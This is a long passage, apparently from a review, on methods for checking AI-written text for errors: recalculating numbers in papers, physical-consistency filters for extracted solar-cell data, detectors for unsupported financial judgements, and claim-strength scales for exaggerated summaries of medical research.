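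The researchers planted 45 numeric errors in 15 astrophysics papers and another 45 in 15 machine-learning papers. One paper described a method as about 200 times faster, cutting a calculation from 13 hours to 4 minutes. The researchers changed the 4 to a 6, which contradicted the stated speedup because 13 hours divided by 200 is 3.9 minutes.

Skepthical's complete reviews found 80% of the numeric errors in astrophysics and 91% in machine learning. Of the 45 astrophysics errors, 27 (60%) appeared in the reviews' numbers section and another nine appeared elsewhere. Zubeldia and colleagues attribute the section's misses to statements that the module never selected for checking. The fixed functions may have found fewer than 27, because the section also includes findings from a language model that reads the whole paper for remaining problems. The breakdown comes from a single pass by Claude, so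 it is rather rough.

GPT-5.5 also found 80% of the numeric errors in astrophysics, with a one-sentence instruction and no code. Claude Code, a programming agent given detailed instructions, found 91% by writing its own scripts. The fixed functions didn't give Skepthical a higher detection rate, but they let an author inspect exactly how it reached a verdict.

False alarms were rare. Skepthical raised 205 objections of all kinds to the unaltered papers, and an automatic panel judged about seven of them clearly false. The researchers don't give a separate figure for numeric objections.

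### Why agreement costs recall

To illustrate the effect of the agreement rule, suppose each model selects 80% of the statements worth checking and misreads the number in 5% of those it selects. Suppose also that the two models make their choices and mistakes independently.

| | One model | Two models that must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Selected and read correctly | 76% | 58% |
| Selected but misread | 4% | at most 0.16% |

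A misread number often fails its check even though the paper is right, so discarding misreadings prevents false alarms and raises precision. But recall falls, because the module can't find an error in a statement it has discarded. Real models tend to overlook and misread some of the same things, which would make both effects smaller.

The rule may also discard statements for trivial reasons. Two models could choose the same sentence but quote different parts of it, or one could label a check "difference" and the other "ratio". Zubeldia and colleagues don't report how many statements they lost this way.

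The two-out-of-three vote in Zhang's benchmark is less strict, since one program can be wrong. If each program is right 80% of the time and mistakes are independent, at least two of the three will be right in about 90% of cases, while two programs would both be right in only 64%. A third extractor might similarly recover some of the statements that Skepthical loses, but it would require another reading of the paper.

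In the stock report, whether a check finds the error depends on which statements it uses. Adding the two employees' incoming stock gives 91 + 369 = 460, which matches the reported total. But the report also lists all seven incoming quantities, which add up to 469, so a check that adds those would find the error.

### A relation between physical measurements

Scientific data can sometimes also be checked against the laws of physics, which connect the values. In *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics*, Shabih, Näsström and colleagues (2026) use a language model to collect measurements of perovskite solar cells from published papers. Before storing an entry, their software rejects physically impossible combinations of values, such as those that put a cell's efficiency above the theoretical limit.

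A textbook formula connects four of the values that such papers usually report:

efficiency = V × J × F / P

V is the voltage with no current flowing, J is the current per unit of area with no voltage across the cell, and F is the fill factor, the fraction of V × J that the cell can deliver as power. P is the power of the incoming light, usually 100 milliwatts per square centimetre. Under that light, a cell with a voltage of 1.10 volts, a current of 24.0 milliamps per square centimetre and a fill factor of 0.80 has an efficiency of 21.1%.

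If a model misreads the voltage as 1.20, the formula gives 23.0%, which no longer matches the recorded efficiency, and the verifier can reject the entry without looking at the paper again. But if the model also misreads the current as 22.0, the efficiency is still 21.1%, because 1.20 × 22.0 and 1.10 × 24.0 both equal 26.4, and both errors pass the check. The 0.10-volt error would misplace this cell by about four years of progress, since Shabih and colleagues estimate that the typical voltage loss in these cells has fallen by about 0.025 volts a year.

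Two misreadings are unlikely to cancel exactly. A more likely error is copying all four values from a different cell in the same paper. Those values would satisfy the formula because they were all measured on the same cell, so the entry would pass the check even though every value was wrong.

The researchers write that their filters can make the automatic database more consistent than the one people compiled by hand. This is plausible, but consistency is weak evidence of accuracy. If software removes every entry that breaks a rule, the remaining entries will follow the rule however badly the model extracted the data. A person who faithfully copies a misprint from a paper may create an entry that breaks the rule.

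Comparing the extracted values with the papers is much better evidence. Shabih and colleagues did this for 101 cells from 20 papers, after resolving disagreements between the human experts who had read the papers. For the best three models, more than 90% of the extracted values were correct.

### Errors that recalculation passes

**The wrong base period.** In one of the benchmark's examples, DeepSeek-R1 gave Shenzhen's total sales as 4.529 million yuan, which was the total for January to May instead of the first quarter. The sentence doesn't mention a period, so the question made from it might not either, and the programs could calculate the five-month total and confirm the wrong figure. Percentages have the same problem. "Admissions fell 5.8%" is correct if the hospital's figure is compared with May's, but in an annual review most readers would assume a comparison with June of the previous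 year. A question writer that is also given the report's title and the surrounding paragraphs could avoid some of these errors.

Programs can calculate a total from the wrong rows. Suppose a table shows 40 sales in the north, 60 in the south and 100 in a row labelled "Total". A program that adds the whole column gets 200. If two of the three programs do this, the check accepts a report that gives the total as 200 and penalises one that gives it as 100. The question can also be too vague to identify the right row. In the example Zhang and colleagues use to instruct their question writer, the sentence gives two sales figures, 116 and 39, for a car called the Odyssey. The question asks for "Odyssey" twice, without specifying which figure belongs where.

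Deciding whether two numbers describe the same thing is hard even for specialised software. Pang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Document-Level Tabular Numerical Cross-Checking*, trained models to find repeated facts in the tables of Chinese financial documents, so that a simple rule could compare the values. They hid the numbers from the model that made the final decision, because it could otherwise have learned to pair equal numbers and missed the unequal pairs that a check needs to find.

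An auditor's report in the collection has about 8,800 numbers in its tables and 1,130 pairs of numbers that state the same fact. One version of the system found 87% of these pairs, and 87% of the pairs it proposed were correct. At those rates, it would miss about 150 real pairs per report and propose about 150 false ones. Many of the false pairs would contain different numbers and so raise false alarms, which would probably far outnumber the real inconsistencies in a professionally prepared report.

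**Number words.** A search for digits misses the stock report's statement that incoming stock was "slightly higher" than outgoing stock, just as it misses "halved" in the hospital report. Incoming stock was 68% higher. Before software could test the statement, someone would have to decide how large a difference still counts as slight.

**A calculation can be correct but measure the wrong quantity.** The stock report concludes that Li Kaihua is more efficient than Wang Jing because the movements Li handled were larger on average. Even correct averages wouldn't support that conclusion, since they measure volume and the table doesn't record how long any movement took.

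The benchmark's reference material contains a similar error. To measure coverage, Zhang and colleagues had language models draft the important points for each report and had people check them for factual accuracy. One approved point for the stock table is that Li Kaihua's inventory fell from 41 to 16, possibly because of unrecorded withdrawals. Both numbers are in the table, but they are the remaining stock of two different products. The table doesn't show a fall in either product's stock, so there are no missing items to explain.

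## Financial summaries: judgements that contain no figures

A summary of a company's accounts can mislead without containing a wrong number. "The company maintained stable net debt" has no figure to look up, and nobody can check "stable" without first deciding what it means. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, tried to automatically detect such judgements, as well as invented amounts of money and other invented numbers. Their detector for judgements worked badly, for reasons that would affect many similar checks.

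The summaries came from versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a small open model far weaker than current ones. Its error rates are therefore poor evidence about today's systems, but the study is still a useful test of the detectors.

Each version summarised 240 short financial texts. Of these, 160 were synthetic and 80 came from American companies' annual reports. Half of each group contained absolute amounts, such as revenue in dollars. The other half could contain percentages but no absolute amounts, so a faithful summary of those texts should contain no absolute amounts either.

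Li and Liu compared the base model with two versions they had trained further, called the "language-trained" and "calculation-trained" models here. They trained the language-trained model on 1,000 examples of financial writing. The calculation-trained model was also trained on 500 questions and answers about finance and 2,000 calculation exercises.

One of the texts reported that Nvidia's data-centre revenue was up 142%, and the base model repeated this correctly. The calculation-trained model wrote that the company had revenue of USD 1.3 billion, growth of 11%, operating cash flow of USD 1011 million and stable net debt. The text contained none of this and didn't mention debt. "USD 1011 million" appeared in half of that model's summaries and "maintained stable net debt" in 7%, so the model had evidently memorised stock phrases.

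### Three levels and their detectors

Li and Liu sort errors by how hard they are to detect:

| Level | Example | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Amounts of money | "USD 1.3 billion" | Searches for a currency sign or code next to a number |
| 2. Other absolute numbers | "3.3 billion" | Extracts the number and looks for it in the input |
| 3. Judgements and trends | "maintained stable debt levels" | Searches for typical phrases, then looks for the key word in the input |

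The first detector should flag only amounts that the input doesn't support, but it also flagged correct ones. For company filings that contained amounts, it flagged 35% of the base model's summaries. Li and Liu attribute these flags to amounts that the model had copied correctly in forms such as "$X million".

The third detector uses a list of phrases about trends and conditions. When it finds one in a summary, it searches the input for the phrase's exact key word, such as "stable" or "increased". If the word is there, the claim passes.

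When the input contains amounts, the detector flags a judgement only if the summary has also triggered one of the two number detectors. A summary with correct numbers could therefore call rising debt stable and pass. This is a strange rule because the check is for claims without figures, yet it depends on finding a problem with the figures.

### What the detectors counted

The table shows the share of summaries that each detector flagged. The last row is for a fourth model, which the researchers trained on 3,500 examples of financial writing, the same number as for the calculation-trained model.

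| Model | Amounts of money | Other numbers | Judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.4% | 3.3% | 17.9% |
| Language-trained | 82.5% | 34.6% | 3.8% |
| Calculation-trained | 90.8% | 45.8% | 13.3% |
| Language-trained, 3,500 examples | 64.6% | 16.2% | 9.6% |

Some of these figures differ slightly elsewhere in the paper. The first rate for the base model also appears as 5.8% and as 15 summaries out of 240, which would be 6.3%. These differences are too small to affect the comparison with the trained models.

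A larger discrepancy concerns the calculation-trained model, for which the abstract gives 98% instead of 90.8%. The first detector flagged an amount in 218 of the model's 240 summaries, which is 90.8%. No table gives an overall rate of 98%. The closest figure is 97.6%, which covers only the 207 summaries that contained a known stock phrase. The detector flagged 202 of those and 16 of the other 33. The abstract's number could also come from an earlier round of results, since the paper mentions an older rate of 97.5% for synthetic inputs with amounts. Either way, it describes a subset, so 90.8% is the figure to compare with the other models' overall rates.

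Li and Liu used the fourth model to test whether the calculation exercises caused the damage or any extra training would have. Training on more financial writing lowered the rate of flagged amounts from 82.5% to 64.6%, while training on the same volume of data with calculations included resulted in a rate of 90.8%. They conclude that the type of training data matters more than the volume.

That may be right, but in all 27 synthetic cases that the researchers report, the fourth model repeated one sentence until it ran out of space, which left little room for invented amounts. They accept that this makes the 17.9-point fall doubtful, but consider the 26.2-point gap to the calculation-trained model unaffected. Both differences are calculated from the same 64.6% rate, so if that rate is artificially low, the gap is too large. For judgements, extra writing examples alone raised the rate from 3.8%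 to 9.6%, more than half of the way to 13.3%.

The second detector also has a problem. It flagged nothing in any summary of an input without amounts, even though the first detector flagged at least 90% of those summaries for each of the two main trained models. These errors should have been the easiest to find, because a plain number such as the "1038 million" in "USD 1038 million" can't match anything in an input that has no amounts.

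Two people checked a sample of the summaries by hand. Using only the cases in which they agreed, their labels give the following results:

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amounts of money | 92.6% | 98.9% | 2.1% |
| Other numbers | 95.1% | 53.4% | 40.0% |
| Judgements | 67.9% | 54.3% | 19.5% |

These rates are per summary rather than per claim. The judgement detector has almost the same recall as the second detector but half its miss rate, because fewer summaries contained an unsupported judgement.

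Performance on judgements is probably worse than reported. The two annotators disagreed in 40 of 150 cases, compared with eight for amounts of money, and Li and Liu excluded those cases from the calculation. A detector would presumably find them difficult too.

### Faithful paraphrases flagged as errors

The third detector flagged 43 of the base model's summaries for unsupported judgements, more than it flagged for either of the two main trained models. Of these 43, 33 came from synthetic inputs without amounts. Li and Liu explain that the base model was faithfully repeating statements from the input, such as that something "remained stable" or "increased".

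This explanation doesn't fit the rule as described. If the input contains "stable", the word search should find it and pass the claim. Either the software didn't apply the rule as written, or the summaries expressed the same facts in different words. The Nvidia text illustrates the second possibility. It said revenue was "up" 142%, while the base model wrote of a "significant increase", and a search of the input for "increase" finds nothing.

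The word search can also pass a false claim. Suppose an input states that operating margins remained stable, and the summary says that net debt remained stable. The word "stable" occurs in both, so the search accepts the claim. The digit search made the same mistake with the hospital's 388 risk assessments.

The false alarms also made it harder to compare the models. The detector flagged 32 of the calculation-trained model's summaries and 43 of the base model's. To test the difference, Li and Liu applied McNemar's test, which counts only the inputs where the detector flagged one model's summary and not the other's. Their figures imply that the detector flagged only the base model's summary on 38 inputs and only the calculation-trained model's on 27. The p-value was 0.215, meaning that a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five if the detector were equally likely to flag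 either model.

So the test found no clear difference between a model that mostly repeated its source and one that invented debt levels. If all 33 flags on the synthetic inputs were false alarms, the base model would have ten flagged summaries left (4.2%) and would look much better than the calculation-trained model instead of slightly worse.

The comparison with the language-trained model is arguably more worrying. Only nine of that model's summaries were flagged, significantly fewer than the base model's (p < 0.001). Someone who read only this result would conclude that training on financial writing had made the model more careful with its judgements. Although the test can rule out chance, it can't show that the detector was counting paraphrases.

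Li and Liu suggest that developers should consider using a model only if fewer than 15% of its summaries contain unsupported judgements. Based on the published rates, the base model would fail this criterion. Both of the main trained models would pass it but fail the criteria for numbers by a wide margin.

They also advise treating the rates for judgements as lower bounds, because the phrase list is incomplete. But the base model's measured rate can't be a lower bound if its true rate is near zero, as they believe. They base that belief on an inspection of flagged summaries, which can reveal false alarms but not the unsupported judgements that the detector missed. Across the models in the hand-checked sample, the detector failed to flag 16 summaries that contained an unsupported judgement.

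### What "stable debt" would have to mean

A better detector would have to compare the claim with the accounts, which requires a named quantity, a comparison period and a threshold for how much change still counts as stable.

Suppose a company's total debt was $100 million a year ago and is $104 million now. The change is

(104 − 100) / 100 = 4%.

| Standard | Verdict on "debt was stable" |
|---|---|
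| Stable means a change of at most 3% | Wrong |
| Stable means a change of at most 5% | Right |

Both standards are reasonable, and the sentence doesn't indicate which one applies. Two verifiers could calculate the same 4% and disagree without either making a mistake. Even with perfect data and arithmetic, a verifier can't reach a verdict unless someone supplies the threshold.

The choice of quantity can matter just as much. Net debt is debt minus cash. If the company's cash rose from $20 million to $30 million over the same year, its net debt fell by 7.5%, from $80 million to $74 million. Net debt was then not stable under either standard, and it fell while total debt rose.

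The period matters because small changes add up. If total debt was already $103 million three months ago, it rose by only 1% in the latest quarter and passes both tests. A company whose debt grows by 4% every year would meet the 5% standard each time but owe 22% more after five years.

Some words are easier to check. In an example from Cao and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote in a summary of a filing that net income and net sales had increased between 2017 and 2018 while gross profit had decreased as a percentage of sales. The sentence contains no amounts and is faithful to the filing. The filing gives net income of $57.8 million for 2017 and $80.9 million for 2018 without describing the change as an increase, but a program can compare the two figures. Checking "increased" requires a quantity and a period, but no threshold unless tiny changes shouldn't count. Checking "strong" requires more than checking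 "stable", because someone must also decide whether to compare the company with its own past, its competitors or a forecast.

The simplest remedy is to set the threshold before the model writes anything. A bank could instruct both the model and the verifier that debt is stable if total debt is within 5% of its level a year earlier. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with investment recommendations. It divides a report's estimate of a share's value by the current price, and counts a result of 1.10 or above as "buy", 0.90 or below as "sell" and anything in between as "hold". For a share that costs $100, an estimate of $109 means hold and $110 means buy. Anyone can repeat this calculation, though the 10% margin is somewhat arbitrary and the result doesn't show whether the estimate itself is sound.

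Alternatively, the software could print the change beside the judgement, as in "debt was stable (+4%)". Readers with a stricter standard for "stable" could then disagree without looking up the accounts.

### Checks with stronger models

A stronger language model could recognize that "up 142%" and "a significant increase" mean the same thing, which would remove many of the false alarms above. Recent studies offer less evidence on whether such models handle missing thresholds well.

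Haque and colleagues, who work at JPMorganChase, tested investment reports from four commercial research agents, programs that search the web and write long reports. GPT-5 split the reports into claims, and GPT-4.1 compared each claim with the web page that the report cited for it. GPT-4o took over when the software couldn't extract the page. The shares of supported claims in one set of reports were:

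| Agent | Numeric claims | Descriptive claims |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 84.9% | 89.4% |
| Gemini | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Grok | 50.2% | 61.9% |
| Perplexity | 73.7% | 88.7% |

Descriptive claims scored higher for every agent, but this doesn't show that judgements are safer than numbers. The category includes plain facts, such as a lawsuit or a change of policy, and each report had only about four or five descriptive claims. A verifier that is more lenient with words than with numbers would also produce this pattern.

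The same researchers compared three language models with financial experts as graders of whole reports. All the graders used the same written guidance on qualities such as coherence and analytical depth, with four grades from poor to excellent. GPT-5 agreed with the experts 80% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 31%. The test covered 32 reports, and grading a report differs from checking a sentence. But the results suggest that a written standard leaves a lot to the grader's judgement, even when the grader is a capable model.

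Sorting claims by type before checking them can help with the arithmetic. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a system that sorts financial claims into six types and checks each with a different method. It found 90.2% of the wrong claims in a test set, with a precision of 92.7%. None of the six types is for judgements. The system would probably treat "Debt was stable" as a comparison and check it by recalculating the change, which gives 4% but doesn't establish whether a 4% change counts as stable.

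Hedged wording such as "approximately" and "roughly" accounted for 52% of this system's false alarms. Like "stable", these words leave the reader to guess how close is close enough. If the exact total is $4.1 billion, "roughly $4 billion" is 2.4% too low. Most people would accept that, but it is well outside the 0.5% error that Guo and colleagues allow for recalculated figures.

*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) uses error categories that are more relevant to judgements without figures. GPT-4.1 checks summaries of financial texts for ten kinds of error, including unsupported inferences, overgeneralisations and dropped qualifiers, which can turn a tentative statement into a definite one. It checks each summary twice, and the summary counts as faulty if either check finds an error.

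This should raise recall but also produce more false alarms, the reverse of the agreement rule in Zubeldia's paper reviewer. It also means the system applies the stricter reading when a judgement has no stated threshold. If one pass treats a 4% rise in debt as stable and the other doesn't, the system flags the summary, whereas a rule that required both passes to find an error would not.

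## Research summaries: conclusions stronger than the study

A summary of a study can copy every figure correctly and still claim more than the researchers found. Often only a few words change, as when a finding about 212 patients becomes a statement about patients in general, or "was associated with" becomes "lowers". *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) measured how often language models broaden conclusions in this way.

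The 4,900 summaries came from ten models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3.3, Claude 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek. They covered 100 abstracts from medical journals, 100 from general science journals such as *Nature*, and 100 full medical articles. All ten models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Three ways to broaden a result

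The researchers looked for three kinds of shift between the original text and the summary:

| Shift | Original | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| From a studied group to a general statement | Two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes | Dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes |
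| From past to present tense | Coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats | Coffee "does not significantly increase" them |
| From description to advice | The results support the Mediterranean diet for people who already have heart disease | The diet "should be considered" for these patients |

Linguists call a general statement without a quantity a *generic*. "Children like sweets", for example, could mean some, most or all children. The dulaglutide summary omits the doses and the 26 weeks. It also calls the drug safe, a judgement that the abstract's conclusion doesn't make.

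Changing a study's result from the past tense to the present implies that it holds now for people outside the study. Turning the result into advice goes further, because the researchers may have held back a recommendation for lack of evidence. A rule against giving advice would also catch added recommendations, but these were rare. Given a simple request for a summary, GPT-4 Turbo introduced advice in 5 of 200 summaries and a generic (a general claim that doesn't say how many people it covers) in 51.

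Two experts coded each text as "generalised" if it contained at least one conclusion of these kinds, and otherwise as "restricted". A third researcher, who didn't know where the texts came from, recoded 100 of them. Agreement was good, with a kappa between 0.79 and 0.95 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Peters and Chin-Yee counted an overgeneralisation when the summary was generalised and the original wasn't. They did not judge whether the evidence justified a conclusion.

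### Rates by model

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many of the summaries did.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
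| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 | 51% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 89% | 93% |

The study's abstract gives a range of 26–73% for DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3. Those figures are the excess over the original 20%.

The rates depend heavily on tense. For the four older models, Peters and Chin-Yee break the totals down by type of shift, and in every condition the number of overgeneralising summaries equals the number that moved from past to present tense. GPT-4 Turbo, for instance, overgeneralised in 41 of 200 summaries and changed the tense in 41, although it introduced a generic in 51. The totals probably match because generics are in the present tense by definition and recommendations usually are too, so a text with any generalised conclusion will nearly always contain one in the present tense.

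Top medical journals commonly prefer the past tense. In the general science journals, 88 of the 100 abstracts already had a generalised conclusion, which left the models little room to add more. In GPT-4 Turbo's summaries the number rose to 91, while for the medical abstracts it rose from 20 to 50. The models were therefore partly undoing a convention of medical writing. That can do real damage, as in the dulaglutide summary, but the coffee summary is counted the same way and seems fairly harmless.

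### Asking for accuracy

One prompt, with an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies, roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved with it. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who think of something more after being told not to think of it.

Length is another possible explanation. If the accuracy prompt led to longer summaries, they had more chances to include a generalised conclusion, and one was enough for a summary to count as overgeneralised. The statistical analysis doesn't adjust for length. The researchers also tried only one wording, so the study doesn't show that asking for accuracy backfires in general. Setting the temperature (the randomness of the model's output) to 0 instead of 0.7 cut the odds of an overgeneralised summary by 76%, but most chatbot users can't change that setting.

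### Comparison with human summaries

Experts had summarised the 100 full articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. Their summaries didn't differ detectably from the articles in how often they generalised. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek did differ from the articles, and their odds of containing a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times those of the human summaries.

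Peters and Chin-Yee report an odds ratio of 4.85 as "nearly five times more likely", which overstates the difference because odds are not probabilities. If 30% of the human summaries had contained a generalised conclusion, that ratio would put the models at about 68%, a little over twice the human rate. Similarly, they report 39 times for LLaMA 3.3, but the rates on the medical abstracts were 89% and 20%, a ratio of about four and a half.

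The human writers were specialists addressing other specialists. Writing from a university press office would be a weaker standard, as the history of the next check shows.

### A scale for causal claims

ChatGPT-4o summarised a study of women who had diabetes during pregnancy. In the abstract, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. In the summary, each healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers the risk". Peters and Chin-Yee list this as a change of tense, but it also turns an association into a causal claim, which their coding scheme has no category for.

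A *claim-strength check* does. A verifier assigns both the source claim and the generated claim to one of four levels:

| Level | Type of claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No relation | Drinking wine is not associated with cancer |
| 1 | Correlational | Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates |
| 2 | Conditionally causal | Drinking wine might increase cancer risk |
| 3 | Directly causal | Drinking wine increases cancer risk |

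If s is the level of the source and g the level of the generated text, the verifier flags the claim when

g > s.

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues used a seven-point version of the scale to rate press releases that 20 British universities had issued in 2011. It had separate levels for vague wording such as "linked to" and for "can increase". Among 182 press releases about correlational research, 33% made a stronger causal claim than the journal article. When the press release exaggerated, 81% of the resulting news stories did too, compared with 18% when it didn't.

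In *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*, Wright and Augenstein (2021) tried to automate the comparison on the four-level scale. They assembled 663 pairs of sentences from abstracts and press releases, of which 144 were exaggerations, and tested small models from before ChatGPT. The best model had a macro-F1 of 61% (the average of the F1 scores for each verdict).

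The check can tolerate some mistakes because only the direction of the difference matters. If the source is at level 1 and the press release at level 3, a verifier that puts the press release at level 2 still flags it. When the levels are adjacent, a one-level error can hide the difference. The hardest pairs for Wright and Augenstein's models included a conditional claim and a direct one, as in "might increase" and "increases".

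### From "fewer strokes" to "prevents strokes"

A study might report that a daily walk "was associated with fewer strokes in 212 adults over 65", and a model might summarize it as "A daily walk prevents strokes."

A numeric cross-check has nothing to compare because the summary contains no numbers. A check of names and terms passes the summary because the source mentions both walking and strokes. A verifier that rejects only contradictions may also accept it, as with the hospital's handrails, because nothing in the study rules out that walking prevents strokes. But the study doesn't show that it does, since healthier people may walk more.

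The claim-strength check puts the source at level 1 and the summary at level 3, and flags it. Small changes in the wording separate this check from Peters and Chin-Yee's coding:

| Summary | Contradiction check | Claim-strength check | Generalisation coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A daily walk prevents strokes. | May pass | Flags | Flags |
| A daily walk is associated with fewer strokes. | Passes | Passes | Flags |
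| A daily walk prevented strokes in 212 adults over 65. | May pass | Flags | Passes |
| A daily walk may prevent strokes. | Passes | Flags | Flags |

A system therefore needs both checks to catch the unsupported causal claim and the missing patient group. A summary such as "In a study of 212 adults over 65, those who walked daily had fewer strokes" would pass every check in the table.

"May prevent" is a borderline case. Wang and Yu (2026), in *Who is more likely to make causal claims in observational studies?*, class conditional causal claims as correlational because earlier research found that readers often struggle to tell the two apart. Under their scheme, the last sentence would pass. Using the scheme would also reduce confusion between adjacent levels at the bottom of the scale, but the check would miss a summary that replaced "is associated with" by "probably causes".

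### Recent tests of language models

Wang and Yu's classifier sorts sentences from medical abstracts into causal, correlational or neither, with a macro-F1 of 0.89. Their claim that it has an advantage over the ChatGPT models is out of date, because the comparisons they cite are from 2023 and 2024. For social science, *Capturing causal claims* (2025) reports a similar fine-tuned model that was right on 218 of 246 test sentences. In 21 of its 28 mistakes, it labelled a non-causal sentence as causal.

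A developer can ask a language model about the pair of texts directly instead of assigning levels. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes a checklist for this, with questions such as whether the summary drops words like "may" or "suggests", or presents a preliminary finding as established.

A model that assigns claim-strength levels might go by the topic instead of the wording. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) raises this possibility and reports that GPT-OSS 120B, when rating abstracts from many fields, gave the strongest ratings to those in the formal sciences. This should be less of a problem when comparing a summary with its source, because both are about the same topic and any bias would affect both.

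Judging whether the evidence supports a conclusion at all is harder. Fu, Kang and Zhao (2026) tested this in *CalBrief* with 96 conclusions drawn from sets of related computer-science papers. People had labelled the support for 61 conclusions as moderate and for 35 as weak. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash chose between the two labels with an average macro-F1 of 0.53. Always answering "moderate" gives 0.39, so the models did better, but not by enough to rely on them as the only check.

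When Fu and colleagues added the labels "uncertain" and "insufficient evidence", the average fell to 0.22. Part of this fall is an artefact, because the human labels included neither option, so every use of either counted as an error. Counting both as "weak" afterwards raised Claude's best score to 0.65, higher than the 0.56 it got with only two labels. GPT-4o and Gemini didn't show this gain. A developer might still give a verifier more than two labels and merge them later, after testing whether this helps with the model in use.

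The wording of a task also affects how cautious models are about causal claims. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) presented the same statistical relationship to GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, once for academic scrutiny and once with a request for practical recommendations. Across 480 trials, the models were substantially less cautious when asked for recommendations. This is a good reason to run the check as a separate task, without the user's request for advice in the verifier's instructions.

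### Causal meaning without causal verbs

Many classifiers learn from cue words such as "increase", "lead to" and "contribute to", but a writer can imply a cause without any of them. "If you walk every day, you're less likely to have a stroke" could mean that daily walking predicts a lower risk of stroke or that it reduces the risk. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) classifies such "if-then" statements as implicitly causal, but a verifier that looks for causal verbs could easily put the sentence at level 1.

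Checking one sentence at a time can also miss implied causal claims. A summary might read, "The participants started walking every day. Their risk of stroke fell." Neither sentence contains a causal claim, but most readers will infer that walking lowered the risk. To catch this, the verifier would have to read the two sentences together.

A summary can also broaden the outcome. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (2024) gives the example of a reduced risk of stroke and diabetes that becomes "has health benefits". If the source already makes a causal claim, a check that only looks for a stronger causal claim will accept this summary.

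### When the source itself overstates

All these comparisons treat the source as the standard, but the source may itself overstate what the study showed. Wang and Yu applied their classifier to 91,933 abstracts of observational studies whose conclusions contained a causal or correlational claim, and found causal claims in 31.7%. Some of those may be justified, since a careful observational study can support a causal conclusion. But if a source is already at level 3, the top of the scale, the check can't flag any summary of it, however weak the study.

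*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models handle *spin*, the practice of presenting a treatment favourably when the trial found no significant effect on its main outcome. The study used 30 cancer trial abstracts containing spin, each paired with a version that earlier researchers had rewritten without it. One original concluded that a treatment was "at least as effective" as its comparator, and the rewritten version that it was "not more effective".

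Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 97% of the abstracts correctly as having spin or not, and the average for 22 models was 67%. On a scale from 0 to 10, the models rated the treatment 3.38 points more beneficial on average after reading the version with spin, compared with 0.71 points for human experts. Even the models that were good at detecting spin showed a larger difference than the experts. Treatments also received higher benefit ratings when the ratings were based on the models' plain-language summaries of abstracts with spin, so the summaries had kept the spin.

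Some of that difference may be a reasonable response to different figures rather than gullibility. In one pair, the spun version reports a favourable result for a subgroup (14.4% against 11.4%), and the rewritten one gives the overall result (21.8% against 19.9%), which wasn't significant. But the experts rated abstracts from the same set, and those who read a version with spin gave only slightly higher ratings than those who read one without.

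Asking the models to look for spin before rating the treatment reduced the difference from 3.38 to 1.14 points. This was less effective on 150 abstracts from other fields of medicine, for which GPT-4o had written the versions without spin.

For clinical trials, a verifier can also ignore the abstract's wording and check whether the trial met its primary end point, the main outcome the researchers set out to measure. *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* (Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues, 2026) labelled 250 cancer trials as positive or negative in this way. A summary of a negative trial that says "the treatment works" could then fail the check even if the abstract makes the same claim.

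### Conclusions supported by other evidence

A claim can also be stronger than its source supports and still be true. If a small survey finds that smoking "was associated with" lung cancer and a model writes that smoking causes lung cancer, the claim-strength check flags a true statement, because the verifier compares it only with the survey and not with the decades of other research that support it.

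*Generics in science communication* (2026) found that language models rated scientific conclusions, including generics, higher than laypeople and experts did. It acknowledges that the higher ratings may sometimes be appropriate, because DeepSeek-V3.1 often justified its ratings with established knowledge or related findings. But a model can cite a consensus that doesn't exist. If the wider claim matters, the system should retrieve a second source for it, and the text should separate the study's finding from the wider claim: "This survey found an association, and earlier research has shown that smoking causes lung cancer."

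Some generalisation is legitimate even without a second source. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that inductive science depends on it and that readers want to know what a result means for them now. A person deciding whether to take up walking gets little help from a sentence that reports only what happened to 212 other people. But when someone asks only for a summary of a particular text, Peters and Chin-Yee regard any broadening of its claims as a fault.

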